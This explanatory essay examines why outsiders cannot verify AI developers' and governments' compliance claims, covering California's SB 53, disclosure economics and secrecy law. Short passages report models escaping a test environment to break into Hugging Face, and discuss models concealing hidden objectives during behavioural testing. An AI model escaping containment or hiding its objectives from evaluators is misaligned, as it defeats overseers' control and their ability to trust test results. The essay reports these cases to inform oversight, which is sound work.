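# Unverifiable Claims of Compliance by AI Companies and Governments

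## What a compliance claim is and why its evidence is withheld

A compliance claim is a statement that a system, an organisation or a particular use meets a stated set of rules. AI companies make compliance claims about the models they release, and governments make them about the AI that their armed forces, police and agencies use. The company or government body making the claim usually holds nearly all the evidence, including test results, usage logs, contracts and legal opinions. It often publishes a small part of this evidence and withholds the rest, citing security or commercial confidentiality. Customers, journalists and most researchers must then judge the claim without the withheld evidence.

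These claims now carry legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the act, the state trusts AI companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes.

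Companies make most of their compliance claims in or about two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI's main one is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that each framework sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards, including how it fared under the framework.

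### The parts of a claim

The claim "this deployment complies with all applicable rules" doesn't specify who is making it, which rules and which system it covers, what period it applies to, what evidence supports it, or who judges compliance.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required for such a model. If true, this would violate SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

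The claimant here is a company speaking through an unnamed spokesperson. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. "We are confident that we complied" is easier to defend under that exemption than "we complied", because it is partly about the speaker's state of mind.

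The spokesperson named one law and did not specify the other rules. Compliance with even that law depends on OpenAI's own framework, which OpenAI and The Midas Project read differently. The Midas Project thought the framework's extra safeguards applied to any model with high cyber risk. OpenAI thought they applied only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and settled on its own reading in the model's safety report, the same document in which it reported on the model's tests. A phrase like "all applicable rules" gives a claimant even more room, since the claimant decides which rules apply and need not list the ones it has ruled out.

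A compliance claim can be equally unclear about which system it covers. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. A claim about "this deployment" therefore need not cover the copy that the company's own engineers run. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, but California's public records law does not cover those summaries.

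A compliance claim also covers a particular period. AI systems change constantly, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to carry a validity period, after which nobody should rely on it without a new review.

The rules that companies claim to follow also change. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of the changes, the account did not show how the commitment had changed. This includes the 30% of all changes that the account missed altogether. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu also found,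 without relying on the coding, that developers had replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two people who downloaded a framework a month apart could therefore have different rules. Anthropic does better than most on this point, since it has published full marked-up comparisons for the later revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The dispute depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown it, "based on proxy evaluations" and the judgment of internal experts. A proxy evaluation measures something that should track the property of interest, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy itself. OpenAI therefore inferred its absence from indirect tests, and an outsider would need to know how good the proxies were before giving that inference much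 weight.

OpenAI judged its own compliance. The internal experts included its Safety Advisory Group. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A false compliance claim would be far easier to show to be false if it specified all six parts: the model release, the dated version of the framework, the clause at issue, the period covered, the tests and their pass marks, and the person or body that reached the verdict.

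### Four grades of support

The weakest support for a claim is the claimant's bare assertion. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as an explanation of how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including SB 53. Critics can hold the company to this text, and SB 53 penalizes certain false statements, but the document adds no evidence from anyone other than OpenAI.

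An attested claim is one that a named officer signs and is personally liable for if it is false. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, for example, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States certify their financial reports and risk prison if they knowingly certify false ones. This liability gives the officer a strong motive to check the evidence before signing. AI regulation has little like it so far. SB 53's ban on false statements applies to the developer as a company. Brundage and colleagues include signed management statements only as evidence that an auditor might request and examine.

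Examination by a third party means that someone outside the organisation has seen non-public evidence and reported on it. Examinations in this grade range from a week of queries through the public interface to months inside the company, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to mark the differences. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A promise of access does not earn this grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's undertaking that it "may" give unredacted publications to vetted testers or government agencies "as necessities dictate". The scorers gave that developer 0% for third-party verification of its deployment safeguards because the undertaking did not concern those safeguards.

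The strongest support for a compliance claim is proof that anyone can check. The simplest way to provide it is to publish everything needed to rerun a test: the prompts, the code, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Where the underlying data must stay secret, cryptography may one day provide part of the proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes technology with which a developer could demonstrate compliance without leaking its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This only works for rules that can be written as a calculation. A limit on the number of operations in a training run might qualify, but many of the most important rules are more like a requirement to manage risks responsibly, which can't be written that way.

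A grade applies only to the part of a claim that someone checked, but readers tend to apply it more broadly. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap." The public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, but the auditor's mandate was much narrower. If a third party tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, the results don't show whether the company followed its cybersecurity rules.

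### Reasons for keeping evidence back

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Claimants in general withhold evidence for six kinds of reasons, five of which can be legitimate.

The most serious reason for withholding evidence is that a detailed account of how a model's safeguards work, and where they fail, would also show attackers how to get past them. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as Brundage and colleagues note, and few people would want those details published.

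Companies have a legitimate commercial worry that disclosure would help their rivals. Training methods and internal test suites cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor who reads about them gets them for free. For governments, the closest equivalent is protecting intelligence sources. If an agency discloses which messages an AI system analysed, the people who sent them learn that they were being read and switch to another channel, and the agency cannot get that source back.

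Contracts can also prevent claimants from publishing evidence. A supplier may have promised a customer secrecy about how the customer uses its model, and a government may have promised the supplier secrecy about how the model works. Outside evaluators, too, usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. A claimant bound by such a contract can truthfully say that it is not free to publish, although it agreed to the restriction.

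The most careful analysis of whether a deployment is lawful is often a lawyer's memo. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, but publishing the memo can waive that protection and show opponents in any later lawsuit where the claimant's case is weak. The claimant's lawyers may therefore insist on withholding the document that would best support the claim.

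The remaining reason is embarrassment. The file might contain a failed test or a warning that managers overruled. It might contain almost nothing.

An outsider usually cannot tell whether evidence was withheld to avoid embarrassment or for one of the other five reasons, partly because a blacked-out paragraph looks the same whatever was in it. SB 53 requires developers to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and the developer writing the description has something to lose from disclosure. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but this requirement gives the public no right to read it.

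The other cause, which would remain even if every claimant were honest about its motives, is that the reasons for withholding evidence often apply to the same paragraph. Suppose a company finds that a simple trick defeats its safeguards most of the time. Publishing the result would help attackers and embarrass the company, and both effects grow with the severity of the failure. Showing that the security concern is real therefore doesn't rule out embarrassment as a motive, and publication may be unsafe even when the company has an obvious motive to hide the result.

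Outsiders have a stronger case for seeing evidence whose release would endanger nobody. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a reader needs to assess several common kinds of safety claim, and what is typically missing. For a claim that a model refuses a given share of harmful requests, the missing evidence includes the test prompts, the instructions given to human raters and the reasoning behind the pass mark. Security is a decent reason to withhold the prompts, but it is hard to see how it justifies withholding the reasoning behind the pass mark.

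They propose that a claim should go no further than the evidence someone can review. If public release would be dangerous, independent reviewers should see the material in confidence, and the claim can then stand with qualifications. If even confidential review is impossible, authors may still describe what they did, but may not use it to assert that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The proposal covers papers at one machine-learning conference and would not bind a company's press office. The principle is sound well beyond conferences, because it removes the reward for secrecy without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material.

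### Why publication alone cannot close the gap

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more could never be enough for the most capable systems. Some of the relevant details are rightly confidential, and they expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where the public can't test them, and may publish less about their safeguards as criminals and states look for ways around them. The material also takes expertise to read. Readers can rarely tell from a published score under what conditions the test ran, whether the result carries over to ordinary use, or whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Outsiders also have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns. It concludes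 that independent experts should examine the secret material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

The argument for giving outsiders access depends mainly on the premise that some evidence has to stay secret. If expertise were the only obstacle, companies could publish everything and independent specialists could explain it to the rest of us. This reasoning is convincing, but it does not show that companies now publish as much as they safely can, and the paper itself says they could and should share more. Several of its contributors also work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a professional stake in the remedy they recommend.

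### Compliance and safety

Even if an outsider could confirm that a compliance claim was true, how much that revealed about danger would depend on the rules, which can be weak. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". In Nolan's article, Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarized its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and don't violate it. A company with an undemanding plan can meet those requirements and still release something dangerous.

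In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This may be because the law recognises only four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody does not obviously fit any of them. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California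 after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it then asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

In November, California's attorney general took another route and sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's practices amount to a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the state wins, conduct that triggered no reporting duty under the dedicated safety statute will have been unlawful anyway. That possibility is another reason to ask what "all applicable rules" includes.

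Breaches can be harmless, too. SB 53 requires the report that accompanies a new model to list the languages the model supports. A developer that forgot one would be breaking the law without putting anyone in more danger.

Stricter rules make a compliant developer's systems more likely to be safe, but they don't guarantee it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a regime in which each developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe, and get an international body to approve it. With the right technology, inspectors could probably verify that developers were following their safety cases. Somebody would still have to make sure that the safety cases were good, because following a bad one does not reduce the danger.

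## What an outsider can infer from a claim without evidence

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. On its six-field rubric, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or the reader had no access to the setting in which the test ran. The study was a small proof of concept, and a different rubric would have produced a different figure.

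Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger analysis with a looser standard, graded 412 claims from 92 model cards and evaluation reports on a three-point scale and found only about 38% well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this pattern an "evidential inversion". Results on an ordinary image-recognition benchmark usually come with code and a fixed test set, while the conclusion that a model poses little systemic risk may come with no method that a reader can trace.

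A reader who can't rerun a test can still check whether the reported results support the conclusion. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) does this for the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still placed its models just short of its high-risk threshold, without explaining how it reached that judgment or what results would change it. DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but it didn't state its thresholds either.

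Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out everything a model can do. Meta ran some cybersecurity tests so poorly that when other researchers repeated one set with better methods, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the elicitation examples are cherry-picked, since the companies publish too little for a systematic survey. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, so the company's conclusion was true even though its evidence didn't support it.

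Those reports date from the first half of 2025, and some developers have since published more. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat this as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. Even so, key sections of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

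### How far a bare claim should move an outsider

Since an unsupported claim can be true, an outsider has to decide how much to believe it. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It starts from the odds that the claimant complies, as the outsider judged them before hearing the claim, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the claim is if the claimant complies than if it does not:

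odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider starts out 80% confident that a company complies, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that 98% of compliant companies would claim to comply, as would 90% of violators. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, which raises the odds to about 4.36 to 1 and the outsider's confidence to about 81%.

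The claim raises confidence so little because almost every company would make it, compliant or not. In the table, the starting confidence is always 80% and 98% of compliant companies make the claim. If penalties for false statements cut the share of violators who make it to 40%, the ratio of the two shares becomes 2.45 and confidence rises to about 91%. These percentages are invented to show what the result depends on.

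| Violators who make the claim | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after the claim | Confidence if the company makes no claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.09 | 81% | 44% |
| 40% | 2.45 | 91% | 12% |
| 20% | 4.9 | 95% | 9% |

When nearly every company says it complies, the statement is weak evidence that any one of them does. But if a company has every opportunity to say so and conspicuously doesn't, that is strong evidence against compliance, and an outsider should become much more worried.

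A bare claim also does little to settle disagreements. With a likelihood ratio of 1.09, someone who was 30% confident beforehand moves to about 32%, while someone who was 80% confident moves to about 81%. They remain far apart because they started far apart, and their starting confidence has to come from something other than the claim, such as the company's record or how hard the rule is to follow. Repeating the claim doesn't help, because a company willing to make it once will usually make it again whether or not it is true.

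The improvement from 81% to 91% depends on violators expecting to pay the penalty. Dye (2013) models firms that have a legal duty to disclose important information and assumes that they still weigh the pros and cons of obeying. What they disclose then depends on the size of the damages and the chance of eventually being caught. A law such as California's, which penalizes materially false compliance statements, therefore makes claims more believable only to the extent that companies expect to be caught. A favourable report from an auditor who has seen the evidence can raise confidence much further, though by less if the company could have vetoed an unfavourable one.

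### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender ends up dividing the possible facts into ranges and reporting only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

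A small example shows why the message is vague. Suppose the quality of a company's compliance is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The outsider wants to trust the company as much as it deserves, and the company wants 0.1 more trust than that. If the company could report any figure, it would add 0.1 to the true one. The outsider would then subtract 0.1, which would give the company a reason to add more, so the outsider can't rely on an exact figure.

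Two broad messages, "poor" and "good", can still be informative. Suppose companies below some cutoff *a* send "poor" and the others send "good". The outsider responds with the average quality of each group, which is *a*/2 for "poor" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "good". A company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between these responses, so the trust it wants, *a* + 0.1, must be halfway between them. That gives *a* = 0.3. Companies below 0.3 send "poor" because sending "good" would earn them 0.65, more trust than they want.

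The cutoff falls as the gap between the parties' interests grows. When the gap is 0.25 or more, there is no cutoff and the message carries no information.

Few companies want only slightly more trust than they deserve, which makes their compliance claims less informative. A company that wants customers and regulators to think it compliant, whether or not it is, will send whichever message earns the most trust. If compliant and noncompliant companies all do this, they send the same message, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the outsider learns nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral. Real compliance claims are usually slightly more informative, because false ones carry some legal and reputational risk and some people dislike lying.

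### When silence counts as bad news

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and theories in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Their conclusions are almost opposite.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may put any true label on the box, or none. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this and does best by stating the true number.

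The same reasoning applies when many people decide separately whether to disclose, and economists call the result unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that the silent ones average 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal their grades too. This continues until everyone has disclosed except those at the very bottom, who have nothing to gain from it.

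Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

According to a familiar argument, an AI company with good evidence of compliance would show it. The argument is valid if its assumptions hold, but they are demanding. Disclosure must not be burdensome, outsiders must be able to verify it, and they must know that the company has the evidence and is free to release it.

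### Why secrecy stops the unravelling

Unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Smith simplifies Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which any company that discloses pays a fixed cost, such as the value of what competitors learn. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs *c*. A company at the threshold *T* gets *T* − *c* if it discloses. If it stays silent, outsiders credit it with the average quality of all companies below the threshold, *T*/2. The threshold is where these are equal, so *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even a company with nearly perfect evidence gains nothing by publishing it.

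Secrecy rules work differently, because they prevent some claimants from disclosing at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. Smith sets out one explanation, in which some managers have no information and can't prove it. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The same mathematics applies when a claimant has the evidence but can't lawfully show it.

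Suppose a fraction *p* of claimants face a genuine bar on disclosure, and outsiders can't tell which ones. The rest are free to publish and do so only when it raises the outsider's estimate of them. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The silent claimants then consist of:

- all the barred claimants, a share *p* of the total, with average quality 1/2
- the free claimants below the threshold *T*, a share (1 − *p*)*T* of the total, with average quality *T*/2

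The average quality of everyone who stays silent is therefore

[*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*T*²/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*]

A free claimant exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing, which earns an estimate of *T*, and silence, which earns this average. Setting the average equal to *T* and collecting terms gives *T*² = *p*(1 − *T*)². Taking the square root of both sides and solving for *T* gives

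*T* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*)

If half of all claimants face a genuine bar, *T* is about 0.41. Claimants who face no bar but whose quality is below that level stay silent, and an outsider who meets silence should lower the estimate of quality only from 0.50 to 0.41. If one claimant in ten faces a bar, *T* is about 0.24, and the outsider should lower the estimate to that level. As *p* approaches zero, so does *T*, and the full unravelling returns.

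Under the same equations, the share of silent claimants that are hiding something poor is 1 − √*p*. If half of all claimants are barred from publishing (*p* = 0.5), about 29% of the silent ones could have published and chose not to. If one in ten is barred (*p* = 0.1), the figure is about 68%. An outsider who assumes that every silent claimant is hiding something would therefore be wrong about most of them in the first case, but not in the second.

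The inference therefore depends a lot on how common genuine bars to disclosure are. Brundage and colleagues consider many safety and security details legitimately confidential, so *p* is well above zero for at least some evidence, but it varies from item to item. Security may justify withholding test prompts, but Stein-Perlman thinks companies could easily explain how they interpret their results. If so, *p* is close to zero for those explanations, and their absence should count heavily against the claim. An outsider does better to assess each missing item separately than to apply one level of suspicion to the whole file.

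In the model, a claimant that is free to disclose its evidence also benefits when outsiders think secrecy rules are broad, because the more companies they believe are barred from disclosing, the less they hold any one company's silence against it. A trusted third party that confirmed which bars were genuine would help honest claimants even if it revealed nothing else. Outsiders could stop holding those claimants' silence against them, and the other silent companies could no longer pass as barred.

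### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Dye assumes that the bar is unrelated to quality, so barred claimants are average. In AI security the two are often linked, because the worst failures are the most dangerous to publish. Silence is then a worse sign than the formula implies. Suppose half of claimants are barred and their average quality is 0.3 rather than 0.5, while those free to disclose are still spread evenly. The threshold then falls from 0.41 to about 0.26. A genuine security reason for withholding a result can therefore be weak evidence that the result was bad.

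This inference also assumes that free claimants know how well they comply, which may not be true for some of the most important rules. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider requirements that a model have no hidden objectives. Developers mostly test for these objectives by observing what the model does. A model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same record as a model that never had one, so passing the test can't establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to a few high-stakes properties and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has some capability.

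They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it, or if the evidence isn't of a kind that could support it. A fragile claim may still be true. A penalty for lying doesn't deter a company that believes its own false claim, which changes the earlier Bayesian example. Suppose half of all violators don't know they are violating the rule and make the claim as often as compliant companies do, at 98%. If the penalty cuts the rate among the other violators to 40%, then 69% of all violators still make the claim. The outsider's confidence that the company complies rises from 80% to only about 85%, instead of 91%.

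Some of this ignorance is the developer's choice. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Developers have the access needed to run such a test, which outside verifiers generally lack. The methods aren't mature enough to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, but "we found no evidence of a violation" should still carry less weight when it comes from a developer that could have looked harder.

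Unravelling also requires a shared understanding of what a disclosure means. Grossman excludes statements like a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can verify them without knowing what "best" means. Many AI rules are similarly vague. Seth and Sankarapu note that the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for how accurate the interpretation must be. A developer could claim compliance by supplying charts that highlight the inputs that seemed to matter, even if the charts poorly reflected how the model reached its answer.

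When a rule has several defensible readings, a company can choose one that it satisfies and sincerely claim to comply. OpenAI's dispute with The Midas Project over SB 53 was partly a case of this. An outsider who learns that OpenAI believes its own claim still has to decide whose reading is right, and Bayes' rule can't determine that. The outsider can use it to estimate separately the probability that the company meets the rule as the company reads it and the probability that it meets the rule as the outsider reads it. A sincere claim is evidence mainly about the first probability.

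Milgrom's proof also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. An outsider reading a system card usually can't, because there is no public list of every test the developer ran. A developer could run twenty tests and publish only the eight best results, and readers would not know that any were missing.

Milgrom offers a partial answer in a second version of the model, in which the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who knows how many facts there are in total, assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A reader of system cards could adopt the same rule, but would need some idea of how many other tests there were.

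Finally, companies and readers may not behave as the theory predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. An AI company that regularly publishes its failures may therefore deserve more trust when it withholds something than one that publishes only successes. Readers may also draw no conclusion from silence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies an "impact gap" between the information developers disclose and any real change in their practices or in public understanding. If customers and regulators treat a missing result like a good one, a company with a bad result has no reason to publish it, so the unravelling never starts.

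## Refusals to confirm or deny, and other legal grounds for secrecy

An outsider should read less into a claimant's silence if the law often prevents disclosure. For federal agencies in the United States, the main statute is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's records. The agency must release them unless it reasonably foresees harm to an interest protected by one of nine exemptions, which cover matters such as national security, personal privacy and commercial confidentiality. An agency that relies on an exemption normally admits that it has the records, but sometimes it gives a Glomar response, which is a refusal to confirm or deny that they exist.

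### The ship and the lawsuit

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to raise it without the Soviet Union knowing. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), an explainer from the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, says the billionaire Howard Hughes provided the cover story by announcing that one of his companies would build a ship to mine the ocean floor. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, began the salvage in June 1974. Reporters learned of the operation after a burglary at Hughes's office, and the story broke in early 1975.

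The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested the CIA's records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the ship. The CIA replied that US involvement in the ship's activities could "neither be confirmed nor denied", and that whether it had any such records was itself classified.

Phillippi sued, and in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, treated the answer to whether the records existed as the thing withheld. It was as if Phillippi had asked for a document reading either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we do not", and the CIA had refused to hand it over. The court accepted that an agency might be entitled to withhold that answer, but it objected that the trial judge had decided the case on two sealed affidavits (sworn statements) that Phillippi's lawyers never saw. It sent the case back and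 told the CIA to explain itself in public first, in as much detail as possible, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation. The judge should consider secret material only after that.

By that time the government had already softened its position slightly, because a tax case in Los Angeles had revealed that it owned the ship. Phillippi still lost. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA did not require the CIA to release the documents, according to the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* from that year.

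### From request to ruling

Today, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has requested records if it concludes that doing either would cause harm that an exemption covers. According to OGIS, agencies ordinarily refuse without searching their files. If only part of a request raises this concern, the agency is supposed to answer the rest normally. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue.

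In court, the agency has to justify the refusal, mainly through an affidavit from one of its own officials. Judges decide the question afresh but give "substantial weight" to the agency's statements about national security, and they accept a justification that appears "logical or plausible". A judge who needs more information can read a classified affidavit in private, without the requester's lawyers.

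This private review gives the judge less to examine than an ordinary FOIA case does, where the judge can read the withheld documents. After a Glomar response, the agency has admitted to no documents and may not have looked for any, so the judge can examine only its explanation. A ruling that upholds the refusal therefore means that disclosure could plausibly do harm, and is not evidence that the agency's underlying conduct was lawful.

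The D.C. Circuit's *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024) shows how far judges defer to agencies. James Connell, who represented a detainee at Guantanamo Bay, had read in a published Senate committee report that some detainees there remained under the CIA's "operational control". In May 2017 Connell requested the CIA's records on this. The CIA eventually released two redacted documents, withheld a third, and refused to confirm or deny that it had any others. More than seven years after the request, the appeals court upheld the refusal. It said the CIA could arguably have given more detail about the secrets at stake, but found the explanation good enough.

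Connell mainly argued that the secret was already public, which is the usual way to defeat a refusal. The test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). As the D.C. Circuit (2021) restated it, the earlier disclosure must match the requested information and be as specific, and it must have become public through "an official and documented disclosure". To defeat a Glomar response, the disclosure must establish whether the records exist.

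Courts read "official" narrowly. The Senate report didn't count, even though the CIA had commented on a draft and taken part in the review that cleared it for release. In an earlier case, the government's own personnel office had written that the CIA kept a man's employment records, and the CIA was still allowed to refuse to confirm or deny it. Courts reason that outsiders may be mistaken, whereas the agency's own confirmation removes any doubt. The court recognises one limited exception, for statements made by an agency's parent department, or by the president or someone speaking on the president's authority.

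The best-known defeat of a Glomar response was based on that exception. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on the use of drones for targeted killing. The CIA wouldn't say whether it had any, because an answer would reveal whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had "an intelligence interest" in them. But officials were discussing the strikes in public. The CIA's director said in 2009 that they were "very precise" and caused little collateral damage, and in 2012 the president's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said the United States carried them out "in full accordance with the law".

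In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on drone strikes, writing that upholding it would endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". The judges found it neither logical nor plausible that the CIA would reveal anything secret by admitting an interest in the strikes. They also did not believe that the agency's director had vouched for the strikes' precision without having seen a single document.

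Brennan's statement was a compliance claim, and the CIA was refusing to admit that it held any evidence on the subject. The ruling makes such a refusal harder to defend after a compliance claim, at least when the claim comes from the agency or from someone speaking for the president. But it didn't entitle the ACLU to read the records. The case went back to the trial court, which had to decide whether their contents were exempt from disclosure.

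### The ordinary duty to list what is withheld

An agency that admits to having records must normally describe the ones it withholds. This description, called a Vaughn index after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), matches each withheld document or category of documents with the exemption the agency thinks applies. The requester can then dispute particular entries, and a judge who reads the documents in private knows what to look for. Without an index, the judge would have to review the documents with no help from anyone who wants them released.

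A newer option, the "no number, no list" response, falls between the index and the Glomar response. The agency admits to having some records but won't count or describe them. The D.C. Circuit thought this was justified only in unusual circumstances and with a particularly persuasive affidavit. By August 2013 the CIA was defending this response to the ACLU's request.

| The agency's answer | Do records exist? | How many, and of what kind? | What can the requester dispute? |
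| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaughn index | Yes | Usually described by document or category | Each exemption claimed |
| "No number, no list" | Yes | Not disclosed | Whether any description would do harm |
| Glomar response | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Whether a yes or no would do harm |

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 similarly requires a public body to tell a requester whether it holds the information, but several exemptions, including the one for national security, can lift that duty and let the body "neither confirm nor deny". A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, without first going to court. However, the act does not cover the intelligence agencies, so nobody can use it to request anything from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the US National Security Agency (NSA). An American can at least make the NSA refuse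 in writing and then challenge the refusal in court.

### What a refusal tells an outsider

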